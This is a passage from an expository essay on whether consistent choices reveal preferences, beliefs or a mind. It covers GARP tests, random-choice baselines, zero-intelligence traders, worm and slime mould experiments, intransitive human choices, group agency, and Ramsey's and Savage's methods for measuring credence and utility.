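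In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) shift the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that a shopper behaves randomly. They conclude that she approximately maximises utility only if her purchases are too orderly to fit that hypothesis. This seems the right starting point for anyone trying to show that an agent has preferences, because otherwise passing a test that nearly everything passes would count in the agent's favour.

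All these calculations assume that the alternative is random choice. A machine that always spends half its money on each fruit buys 4 apples and 2 oranges under A, and 2 apples and 4 oranges under B. Its purchases always maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges, so it would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets, and the test has no power against it.

### Random households and falling demand

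Economists often have only totals, such as how many apples a town bought at each price. These totals usually fall when the price rises. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker showed that households with no preferences would produce the same pattern as the utility-maximising households in the textbook explanation.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, set out his two cases. "Impulsive" households choose at random from what they can afford. If a large number of them have $8 each and pick evenly along the budget line, they will average 4 apples each when apples cost $1 and 2 when apples cost $2. About a quarter will buy more apples after the price rise, since each household picks afresh, but the total halves because the higher price halves the range they pick from.

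"Inert" households buy what they bought last time if they can. Suppose they start out spread evenly along budget A, and the price of apples doubles while everyone receives an extra $4, enough to keep the average bundle affordable. Households that bought 4 apples or fewer can buy the same bundle again. The rest can no longer afford their old bundles, and those that bought more than 6 apples have to buy fewer, because $12 now buys only 6. Total purchases of apples fall, although no household compared its options.

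Becker concluded that demand falls as price rises because people can't buy what they can't afford. He called this "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well", in a passage quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking.

Totals can pass stricter tests too. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) reports that the average choice of Becker's random households satisfies the Weak Axiom when there are two goods. The average is 4 apples and 2 oranges under A, and 2 apples and 4 oranges under B. The machine that splits its money equally buys the same amounts, so the average household would satisfy GARP on any number of budgets. But 91% of the individual households would fail in an experiment as demanding as the one with prizes.

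Looking at the full distribution of purchases instead of the average may not expose the random households either. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) develops a test for surveys that question different households each time. The test checks whether the purchases could have come from a population of rational consumers whose tastes differ in any way. If one group of random households shops under A and another under B, a third of each group will buy so much of the dearer fruit that they could have afforded the same bundle at the other prices. A population of perfect maximisers would produce the same distribution if a third loved oranges, a third loved apples and a third bought mostly whatever was cheaper. Telling the two populations apart would require following the same households from one budget to the other and finding the one in nine that chose like Dora.

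Falling demand is therefore no evidence that individual households have preferences, because it is just as likely if they don't. A firm's purchases may similarly look orderly when they are the sum of what many departments buy, even though no department, and no one at the top, ranks anything.

### Random traders and efficient markets

The economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker had explained how random households respond to prices but not where the prices come from. He held that prices move towards the right level because people with purposes learn from failed plans. About thirty years later, a computer experiment tested this claim.

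Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes teaching a course on program trading. His students traded in a *double auction*, a market where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. The six sellers each had a private cost for every unit, and the six buyers each had a private value. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' trades soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and challenged Sunder to enter his own.

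The program that he and Dan Gode wrote was one line long. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory, learned nothing, and was restricted only from proposing a trade at a loss. In a market of twelve copies, prices varied more than among the students but ended up near the predicted level, and the market was about 99% efficient, virtually the same as the students' market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a programming error that would explain this, and found many bugs but none that changed the result.

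Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and a seller's cost is $60, a trade between them creates a gain of $40 whether the price is $61 or $99. The price only divides the gain between them, so random prices don't reduce efficiency. Efficiency falls if traders make losing trades, miss profitable ones, or let a buyer with a low value take a unit that someone else valued more. The program can't make losing trades, and because its copies keep bidding, they rarely miss profitable ones for long. A buyer with a high value also draws its bids from a wider range, so it tends to outbid one with a low value. But in a simplified model, expected efficiency could fall to about 80% if the market contained an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade.

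Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute this. They argue that prices in the random markets do not really converge, with a typical standard deviation of 8.53, against 1.70 in markets of people. They also deny that the ban on losses is part of the market's structure. A real auction may stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't stop her from bidding more than the goods are worth to her, because the organisers don't know that value. Refusing losses is therefore part of the traders' behaviour, and programs without this restriction did not produce efficient markets.

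The second objection seems right, and it weakens the claim that the traders' behaviour doesn't matter. But it gives little support to inferring minds from efficient markets. The behaviour in question is comparing two numbers, which a vending machine also does when it keeps a can until someone has inserted enough coins.

The objection about prices is more interesting here because it suggests that a steady price is more informative about the traders than efficiency is. Gjerstad and Shachat report that prices were about as steady as in human markets (a standard deviation of 1.74) when the traders were programs that used earlier bids and asks to estimate how likely others were to accept an offer. So a steady price may be evidence that something in the market keeps track of what has happened. Whether a program's estimate is a belief depends on what it takes to have a belief, which we can't learn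 from the price.

### Testing completeness

None of the tests so far could have detected an incomplete ranking. Dora and Emil had to buy some bundle, and the test counted whatever they bought as at least as good as everything else they could afford. Afriat's construction then extends the ranking to bundles that nobody offered them. The function fitted to Emil's purchases ranks 100 apples and no oranges above 20 of each, but other functions that fit equally well rank them the other way. The complete ranking therefore comes from the theorist's choice of function, and Emil may never have compared those two bundles.

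To test completeness, an experimenter needs to distinguish indifference from having no ranking, and can do so by slightly improving one option. The drinker who has never decided between coffee and water might, for example, always prefer water with a slice of lemon to plain water. If she were indifferent between coffee and plain water, transitivity would require her to prefer lemon water to coffee. If she still has no preference between coffee and lemon water, she was not indifferent between coffee and plain water, and her ranking is incomplete.

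She may not report being torn, and with a forced choice she will always take something, so the experimenter can offer swaps instead. Suppose she keeps coffee when offered lemon water, and keeps plain water when offered coffee. These refusals fit a gap in her ranking, but they also fit simple inertia, like that of Becker's households. To check for inertia, the experimenter can hand her plain water and offer lemon water. If she takes it, she is willing to swap when one drink is clearly better.

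The same check applies to a sticky pan balance. The balance stays level with a weight on one side and the same weight plus a grain of sand on the other, so it can't detect an improvement of one grain. If two weights leave it level, and it stays level when a grain is added to one of them, the result looks like a gap, but it shows only that the balance is insensitive.

A device can have a real gap in its ranking, though. Suppose a machine replaces a part only when the new one is lighter and costs no more, or is cheaper and weighs no more. It won't swap a light, expensive part for a heavy, cheap one, or the reverse, even if either costs a cent less. But it will always swap a part for an identical one that costs a cent less. The machine passes every check for a gap in its ranking, so an incomplete ranking is no better a sign of a mind than a complete one.

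### Testing transitivity when choices vary

An agent offered the same two drinks twenty times may not always choose the same one. If it chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, the cycle may reflect its preferences or a single mistake. Suppose an agent ranks the three drinks but picks the wrong one from any pair 10% of the time. Its three choices will form a cycle 9% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses at random. One cycle is therefore fairly weak evidence against a ranking.

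Repeating each choice helps distinguish occasional errors from random choice. Suppose the experimenter offers each pair twenty times and requires the agent to choose the same drink at least fifteen times in every pair. The agent with the 10% error rate will pass about 97% of the time, while an agent choosing at random will pass less than once in ten thousand attempts. The experimenter can then check whether the majorities are transitive. An agent satisfies *weak stochastic transitivity* if, whenever it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. An agent whose preferences really are circular will show three large majorities that form a cycle, which occasional errors can't explain.

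But majorities can also form a cycle when every choice comes from a transitive ranking. Suppose an agent's ranking depends on its mood, and three moods are equally common. In one it ranks tea, coffee, water; in another coffee, water, tea; and in the third water, tea, coffee. It will choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each two-thirds of the time. An experimenter who assumed one fixed ranking with random errors would wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences were cyclic.

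A weaker condition allows for changing moods. A transitive ranking can contain at most two of the preferences tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, so the probabilities of these three choices can add up to no more than 2, however the moods are mixed. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If an agent made each of these choices 90% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, and no mixture of transitive rankings could account for that. An agent that tossed a coin every time would score 1.5 and pass, so here too the experimenter has to check separately that the choices aren't random.

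These calculations assume that each choice is independent of the others. A person may remember that she took tea last time and take it again to avoid seeming fickle, in which case twenty repetitions provide little more evidence than one. Experimenters can reduce this dependence by mixing up the pairs and changing which drink is on the left. They should not average an agent's repeated purchases and test the averages against GARP, because an agent that bought fruit at random would then look as consistent as Becker's average household.

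## Comparing the result with worms, slime moulds, rats and people

Passing even a demanding test shows only that an agent was not choosing at random. If creatures with minds generally passed and creatures without them generally failed, a pass by an unfamiliar agent would suggest that it had a mind, even if nobody could explain why. Biologists, psychologists and economists have tested enough different agents to check whether this pattern holds.

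### A worm on seven budgets

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a microscopic, bacteria-eating roundworm with 302 neurons. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) applied the GARP test to these worms, using two species of bacteria in place of apples and oranges. Worms grow faster on one species (the high-quality food) than on the other (the medium-quality food).

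A worm swallows by pumping its muscular throat, and the experimenters used these pumps in place of money. They assumed that each pump takes in about the same volume of liquid, so doubling the concentration of bacteria doubles the food per pump, which halves the price. They clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams, each carrying one of the foods, so that its head swung from one stream to the other. Electrodes recorded its pumps for twelve minutes, and the more it pumped in one stream, the less it could pump in the other.

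Suppose the high-quality stream has a density of 1 and the medium-quality stream a density of 3. A worm that makes all its pumps in the first stream gets 1 unit of high-quality food, and one that makes them all in the second gets 3 units of medium-quality food. A worm that divides its pumps 60 to 40 gets 0.6 units of the first and 1.2 of the second. The possible mixtures form a budget line like Dora's. Changing the densities produces a new line, and the experiment used seven lines.

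The worms made a larger share of their pumps in the better food as it became relatively denser, but they fed mostly on the other food when the better one was dilute enough. Worms that had spent about a day on a plate with patches of both foods favoured the better one more strongly than untrained worms did. Neither group violated GARP on the seven budget lines, and a utility function that economists often use for human shoppers fitted the choices of both.

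However, Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser picking a random share on each line would pass 87% of the time, so a pass raises the odds that a chooser is a maximiser rather than a random chooser by a factor of only 1.15. They therefore used the worms' measured responses to predict what worms would do on eleven other lines, a test that random choosers pass only 6% of the time. The simulated worms passed at least 98% of the time, but no real worms took this test.

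Each worm also faced only one of the seven lines, so that it would not fill up, and the experimenters tested the averages of 104 trained and 99 untrained worms. Like Becker's random households, worms that each picked a random share would look consistent on average, because they would make half their pumps in each food on every line. Their averages would therefore pass even more often than 87% of the time. The better evidence against random choice is that the average share changed with the food densities instead of staying at half.

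The worms also seemed to obey the law of demand. When the experimenters offered a single food at different densities, consumption fell by about 2% for each 1% rise in price. They defined consumption as pumps multiplied by density, and price as one divided by density, so a worm that pumped at a fixed rate would consume half as much whenever the price doubled. About half of the measured response therefore follows from the definitions. The rest reflects the worms' behaviour, since worms pump faster in denser food.

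### How head bends satisfy GARP

When both foods were available, the worms pumped at nearly the same rate in each, so their choice depended on how long the head stayed on each side. A crawling worm swings its head from side to side and bends further towards the side where an attractive smell or taste is getting stronger. This makes the share of pumps in a food rise steadily as that food becomes denser relative to the other.

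Katzen and colleagues prove that any chooser satisfies GARP if its share of a good never falls as that good becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose two budget lines cross, with high-quality food denser on the second and medium-quality food denser on the first. High-quality food is then relatively cheaper on the second line, so the worm devotes at least as large a share of its pumps to it there. Each of those pumps also brings in more food, so the worm eats more high-quality food on the second line than on the first.

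To violate GARP as Dora did, the worm would have to choose, on each line, a mixture that was also within the other budget. On the first line, it would have to eat more high-quality food than at the point where the lines cross, and on the second line, less. It would then eat less high-quality food on the second line than on the first, which we have just ruled out. With two goods, a longer chain of choices can violate GARP only if some pair of choices does, so this worm would satisfy GARP on any set of budgets.

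The proof requires only that the worm's head bends depend on the two foods in the right direction, not that the worm compare mixtures. A pair of sensory neurons called AWC could help produce this effect. They become active when the worm goes from better food to worse, and earlier experiments showed that activating them cuts a head bend short. The paper proposes that neurons of this kind shorten bends towards worse food while others lengthen bends towards better food, but it does not test the whole circuit.

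AWC's activity did not track the utility of what the worms ate, their preference for the better food, or any other measure of value tested. AWC is only one of twelve pairs of food-sensing neurons, so a signal for utility may exist elsewhere, but the proof shows that the worm could pass the test without one.

It is also unclear what the worms were maximising. They usually ate a mixture, but a worm maximising its intake of food, its intake of high-quality food or, on a simple model, its growth rate would have fed almost entirely on one side. Perhaps worms benefit from variety, or keep checking the other side in case something better turns up. Or perhaps they can't reverse a head bend quickly enough to stay in one stream, in which case the apparent taste for variety in the fitted utility function would come from a physical limit on how they move.

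Katzen and colleagues call the worm's consistent choices *technical rationality*, which they say "neither presupposes nor establishes" that the worm reasons. But they also conclude that the worm maximises subjective value, arguing that it is reasonable to maximise only what one values. The pan balance shows that this doesn't follow from the test. The effect of training is a better reason to think that food has some value for the worm. Training had no such effect on mutants with very little dopamine, a chemical that signals reward in many animals. But these results are evidence about learning, which GARP doesn't test.

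### The same worm choosing between smells

*C. elegans* is less consistent when it chooses between smells and tastes. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with a different substance on either side, and counted how many went to each (*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, 2019). Seven attractive substances at various strengths, along with a neutral liquid, gave them 28 options, 378 pairs and 3,276 sets of three.

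In more than 85% of pairs, most worms went to the option that attracted more worms when offered alone. The experimenters had enough data to classify 351 of the sets of three with confidence. Of the 243 that combined three different substances, 3% formed a cycle.

In one cycle that appeared reliably, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. These were majority choices, so groups of worms with different transitive rankings could in principle have produced the cycle, like the three moods in the drinks example. The experimenters therefore retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they did not have a stable preference for trimethylthiazole.

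The cause is largely a pair of neurons, AWA, that respond to both substances. Diacetyl weakens their response to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate amount of diacetyl in the air made normal worms avoid trimethylthiazole. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor were still attracted to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present. Trimethylthiazole in the air did not make diacetyl less attractive.

The worms also violated the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on what else is available. They preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one when the third option was the neutral liquid. When the third option was trimethylthiazole, they preferred diacetyl by about two to one, although only about a tenth of them went to the trimethylthiazole. Adding trimethylthiazole also increased the proportion of worms that went to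 diacetyl, which violates *regularity*, the condition that a new option never makes an old one more popular. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization in chemosensory pathways* reports similar reversals when the neurons that detect the third smell also detect only one of the original two.

So the same worm species passes one consistency test and fails another. If it has a mind, it has one in both experiments. The experiments differ in whether the options interfere with each other in the worm's sensory neurons.

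### Slime moulds and the unwanted third option

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. In its feeding stage, it is a single large cell that has many nuclei and creeps towards food. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested it for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes the main experiment. One patch of food had 3% oatmeal and was in the dark, and another had 5% oatmeal but was under bright light, which harms the mould. The moulds chose each patch about equally often. The experimenters then added a third patch in the dark with only 1% oatmeal. The moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80% now chose the 3% patch and about 20% chose the 5% patch.

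The mould therefore violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but its choices between pairs were transitive, as Boris's were.

Shops exploit the same tendency in people by displaying a very expensive wine to make the next most expensive look reasonable. Hemingway (2021) notes that frogs and fish are also susceptible to such decoys, and that the conditions that produce the effect are still poorly understood. Latty and Beekman suggest that organisms commonly choose by comparing options with each other instead of valuing each separately.

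The mould may not be comparing values at all. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation based on how it moves. Fluid flows through tubes towards food, and the flow thickens the tubes, which then carry more fluid. A food patch with a small early lead can therefore attract most of the cell. In the paper's mathematical model, this happens only if the feedback is strong enough, and the strength required increases with the number of patches. Adding a patch can therefore change which of the others attracts most of the cell, even if nothing in the mould compares their quality. The mould's mistake may thus have a quite different cause from the human mistake it resembles.

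### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

In the 1970s and 1980s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues tested whether rats and pigeons behave like consumers. In one experiment, rats had a limited number of lever presses to spend on root beer and Collins mix, a soft drink used in cocktails. The experimenters raised the price of one drink by reducing the amount each press delivered, and lowered the price of the other by increasing it. They also adjusted the number of presses so that the rats could still obtain what they had been drinking. The rats switched towards the drink whose price had fallen. Pigeons that pecked keys for food responded to such changes in much the same way.

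Adjusting the budget like this makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 oranges with $8 when apples cost $1 and oranges $2. Apples then go up to $2, and she gets another $4 so that she can still afford the same fruit. If she now buys more than 4 apples, she violates GARP. A shopper who picked a random point on the new budget line would do this a third of the time, compared with one time in nine on Dora and Emil's budgets. A random chooser would pass six such tests about 9% of the time if they were independent. A rat that keeps switching towards the cheaper drink is therefore probably not choosing at random, but the machine that splits its money equally would switch too.

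In a 2006 study, the economist Keith Chen and his colleagues gave capuchin monkeys tokens to exchange for food. The monkeys bought more of a food when its price fell, and standard economic theory described their purchases well. Their choices between gambles fit the theory less well. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, while another showed two pieces and sometimes took one away. Both gave one or two pieces with the same probabilities, but the monkeys preferred to trade with the first experimenter.

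People also dislike losing something they have been led to expect. If the options are described only by the food the monkeys received, the two experimenters offered the same gamble, and preferring one makes no sense. If the description also includes what the monkeys saw first, the gambles differ and the preference is consistent. Whether the monkeys chose consistently therefore depends on how the options are described, as it did for Sen's dinner guest.

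Birds give a mixed result too. Bateson (2002) let starlings choose between food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied. Overall, the birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when a third source was available.

### People who fail

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's choices form a cycle. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. He drew the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and many people picked the one with the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, and the same people picked the one with the better chance.

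After a preliminary session, Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of choosing in cycles, and offered them each pair of gambles twenty times. Most of them chose in a cycle. This shows that a person can follow a sensible rule, such as ignoring small differences in probability, and still violate transitivity. Because he selected the students for this tendency, the result doesn't show how common such cycles are.

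Michel Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) found that mixtures of transitive rankings, like the three moods, could explain much of the data from many experiments designed to produce intransitive choices. This doesn't prove that the people had such rankings, since choices made by tossing a coin would also fit such a mixture.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that were more likely to expose real cycles. They used the fact that "likely to pay more than" is not transitive. Suppose each of the following lotteries is equally likely to pay any of its three prizes.

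| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

If we draw one prize from each of two lotteries, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always chooses the lottery that is likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Such a person has a clear aim and may have worked out the chances correctly. Butler and Pogrebna found cycles in people's choices between lotteries of this kind, and did not think these cycles could be explained by preferences that change but remain transitive.

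People also violate GARP. In 2001 the economist William Harbaugh, who later worked on the worm experiment, and his colleagues had children and undergraduates choose between bundles of snacks and juice on the eleven budgets where only 6% of random choosers satisfy GARP. About three-quarters of the seven-year-olds violated it at least once, compared with a little over a third of the eleven-year-olds and a similar proportion of the undergraduates. Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) gave a similar test to patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region behind the forehead important for judging value. The patients violated GARP more often and more seriously than healthy people.

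A seven-year-old who fails the test still wants the juice and believes that it is in the box. On the same budgets, the simulated worms passed at least 98% of the time and undergraduates about 65%. If we knew only that an agent was either an undergraduate or a simulated worm, a pass would be slight evidence that it was a worm, because it would lower the odds that it was an undergraduate by about a third.

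### Committees and ant colonies

A group can be inconsistent even if all its members are consistent. Suppose the three moods in the drinks example are instead the fixed rankings of the three members of a committee. By two votes to one, the committee prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. The order of voting then decides what they drink. If they vote first between tea and coffee, and then between the winner and water, they drink water. If they vote first between coffee and water, and then between the winner and tea, they drink tea.

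The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. On their view, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change them, and the capacity to act on both. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright could qualify. But a group that forms its views by majority vote will sometimes contradict itself. Suppose three directors vote on whether their firm needs a new machine, whether it can afford one, and whether to buy one. They agree to buy it only if the firm needs it and can afford it. The first director thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks the firm needs the machine but can't afford it, and the third thinks it can afford the machine but doesn't need it. Two of the three then vote that the firm needs the machine, and two that it can afford it, but two also vote against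 buying it.

The directors could avoid this by voting only on need and affordability and letting those results determine the decision. The firm would then buy the machine even though two of the three directors oppose it. List and Pettit hold that a group needs some method of keeping its views consistent in order to be an agent. A committee whose members happened to agree would pass the same tests without any such method. So would a committee that always obeyed its chair, though its choices would reveal only the chair's preferences.

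Groups can also be more consistent than their members. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt (2011) found that individual *Temnothorax* ants changed their preference between two nest sites when a worse third site was available, but whole colonies did not. Nicolis and colleagues attribute the colonies' consistency to how the ants recruit each other. Ants lead nestmates to a good site one at a time, which produces much weaker feedback than the slime mould's tubes, so one site's early lead matters less. Consistent choices by a colony or a firm are therefore weak evidence that its members choose consistently.

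### Three meanings of rationality

The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings of "rationality". Biologists use the word for behaviour that maximises *inclusive fitness*, roughly how successfully an animal passes on its genes, including through relatives. Economists use it for choices that are consistent enough to be described as maximising some utility function. Psychologists and philosophers use it for decisions an agent reaches by reasoning. As Katzen and colleagues point out, an agent can have any one of these without the others.

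The worm's food choices are consistent without any sign of reasoning. They don't seem to maximise its growth, so they may not be best for its fitness. The person who chooses the lottery that is likely to pay more is inconsistent but reasons well.

An animal can also benefit from being inconsistent. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible may violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen because the food on offer now can indicate what will be on offer soon. A bird might do best to ignore a poor berry if a better one is likely to reappear, but to eat it if the other food nearby suggests that nothing better is coming. Evolution may favour consistent choices in some environments and inconsistent ones in others, so knowing that an animal evolved isn't enough to predict which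 it will make.

Kacelnik's distinction explains why the results don't separate creatures with minds from creatures without them. The axioms test for rationality in the economists' sense, which the worm can satisfy by steering and the undergraduate can violate by following a sensible rule. Reasoning would be much stronger evidence of beliefs and desires. Consistency does seem to reflect something about people's minds, since it improves between the ages of seven and eleven and declines after some kinds of brain damage. But we already know that people have minds, and among them a GARP score may indicate how well some mental abilities are working. A high score from something else doesn't necessarily indicate that it has those abilities.

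### Whether the worm is mindless

So far the worm has been an example of something that satisfies the axioms without having a mind, but not everyone would agree that it lacks one. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, Reid (2023) argues that even slime moulds sense, remember and make decisions, and notes growing challenges to the belief that cognition requires a nervous system.

An experiment on how slime moulds search for food illustrates what he has in mind. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) describes placing moulds between two strips with different amounts of food along them, and compares ten rules for predicting their movements. The rule that fitted best made the probability of advancing along a strip proportional to the number of patches of food already found there, plus one. Under this rule, a mould that had found five patches on the right and two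 on the left would go right with a probability of 6/9, or two-thirds. To follow the rule, a mould needs some lasting trace of what it has found.

Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Decision Making in Plants*, go further and argue that bacteria and plants make decisions. For them, an organism makes a decision when it selects between courses of action by using information to evaluate them. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the concentration of a substance at different moments and changes direction accordingly. Dodder, a parasitic plant, grows towards a tomato plant rather than a wheat seedling when both are nearby, but grows towards wheat if there is nothing else.

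Critics may reply that real decisions require conscious deliberation, or at least internal representations. Lee and colleagues answer that requiring deliberation would also rule out many unconscious human decisions, and that cognitive scientists no longer assume that cognition requires representations. But even if they are right about decisions, it doesn't follow that bacteria have beliefs and desires. If a belief has to represent the world truly or falsely, anyone who claims that bacteria have beliefs must address whether bacteria represent the world.

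If the worm has a mind, it is no longer an example of a mindless agent that passes. The pan balance and the machine that splits its money equally are still examples, and the seven-year-olds still have minds and fail. The case for the worm's mind rests on its senses, its memory and its ability to learn which food is better, not on its satisfying GARP, so its cyclical choices between three smells are no reason to reject that case.

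## Deriving degrees of belief and desire from choices

When Anna chooses tea over coffee, she knows what she will get. Choices like this yield a utility function, but that function contains no beliefs. It would be the same whatever she thought about tomorrow's weather. To learn what she believes, an observer has to see her make choices whose results depend on something she is unsure of.

Such choices depend on both beliefs and desires. A man who takes an umbrella may expect rain, or he may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. An observer can separate the two explanations by offering gambles with the same prizes but different conditions for winning them. If a theatre ticket is the prize for betting correctly on either rain or snow tomorrow, someone who bets on rain apparently thinks rain is more likely than snow. With more choices of this kind, the observer can try to assign her a *credence*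 in rain, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To calculate the *expected utility* of a gamble, we multiply the utility of each prize by the agent's credence that she will win it, then add the results.

### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a way to measure both credences and utilities. The difference between firm and weak belief seemed to him to lie in how far we would act on the belief. He did not think people could learn by introspection how strongly they believe something, since nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs his method in four steps.

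Suppose Freya ranks four prizes in the order theatre ticket, paperback, slice of cake, pencil. An observer finds that she is indifferent between the two options in each row of this table.

| One option | The other option | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| ticket if heads, pencil if tails | pencil if heads, ticket if tails | her credence in heads is 0.5 |
| paperback | ticket if heads, pencil if tails | the paperback is worth 0.5 |
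| cake | paperback if heads, pencil if tails | the cake is worth 0.25 |
| cake | ticket if rain, pencil if dry | her credence in rain is 0.25 |

The inference in the first row depends on her preferring the ticket to the pencil, but not on how strongly she prefers it. If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would choose to win the ticket on heads, and if she thought heads less likely, she would choose to win it on tails. The inference works only if she doesn't care how the coin lands for its own sake. Ramsey called a proposition *ethically neutral* if the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it is true.

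A utility scale, like a temperature scale, needs two arbitrary starting points, so we set the ticket at 1 and the pencil at 0. An even chance of either is then worth 0.5, and so is the paperback, which Freya values equally. An even chance of the paperback or the pencil is worth 0.25, and so is the cake. We can repeat this step to fill in the scale as finely as we like. To extend the scale upwards, we assign 2 to a prize so good that Freya values an even chance of it or the pencil exactly as much as the ticket.

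The last row replaces the coin with the weather. If *r* is her credence in rain, the gamble is worth *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 0, which is *r*. She values the gamble as much as the cake, so *r* is 0.25. In general, if she is indifferent between a prize *Z* and "*X* if rain, *Y* if dry", her credence in rain is (*u(Z)* − *u(Y)*) / (*u(X)* − *u(Y)*).

The observer should get the same credence in rain with other prizes. "Ticket if rain, paperback if dry" ought to be worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625, so Freya should refuse to swap it for anything worth less. If she valued it at 0.75, the observer would calculate her credence in rain as 0.5 instead of 0.25, and she would have no single credence to measure. Ramsey's axioms therefore require much more than completeness and transitivity, including that differences in value behave like differences between numbers and that the observer get the same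 results with any neutral fifty-fifty proposition.

Ramsey assumed that people choose the option with the best expected results given their beliefs, though he thought this only a useful approximation to the truth. Bradley defends the assumption by arguing that measuring anything requires some theory of it, and that Ramsey was trying to measure degrees of belief, not to prove that people maximise expected utility. This defence is fair, but because the method assumes that the agent has beliefs, it is of limited use to an observer who doesn't yet know whether the agent has any.

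Ramsey's method would assign a modified pan balance the same degrees of belief and desire as Freya. Each arm has four hooks instead of a pan, one for each combination of coin and weather. The two rain hooks are 1 cm from the pivot and the two dry hooks are 3 cm from it. The ticket is represented by 4 grams, the paperback by 2, the cake by 1 and the pencil by no weight. To offer the balance a choice between two gambles, we assign one to each arm and hang on each hook the weight for what that gamble pays in that case. An arm's turning force is the sum of each weight times its distance, so the arm with the higher expected utility sinks. Cake in every case gives 1 × (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 8. The ticket if it rains and the pencil otherwise gives 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, so the beam stays level. Ramsey's method therefore assigns the balance a credence of 0.25 in rain, and would do so even if it were raining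 on the balance.

### What Savage's axioms add

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the best-known set of axioms for deriving credences and utilities together. Savage distinguished *states*, such as rain and dry weather, from *consequences*, such as getting the ticket. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state. Savage required the agent's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive, and to meet several other conditions.

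The most important axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. Savage also required that an agent who prefers the ticket to the pencil must prefer it whether or not it rains, and that an agent who would rather bet on rain than on snow must do so whatever the prize. The agent must prefer at least one consequence to another. It must also be possible to divide the states into pieces so small that adding any one of them to a bet would not reverse a strict preference, which requires infinitely many states. A technical axiom covers acts with infinitely many consequences.

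If an agent meets these conditions, exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) reproduce its ranking of acts through expected utility. The observer no longer has to find a neutral coin. *Role of subjective probability and utility in decision making* offers an alternative to Savage's scheme that works with any number of states, but it lets the agent randomise evenly between two acts.

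People reliably break the sure-thing principle. Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1979 with a problem that can be recast as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. One option pays 2,400 Israeli pounds whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. Most people take the certain 2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, most people switch to the option with the chance of 2,500, even though the two options still pay the same as each other on every ticket that changed. Savage's theorem gives these people no credences, yet they surely believe that ticket 1 is unlikely to come up.

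### The attempt to measure belief in a laboratory

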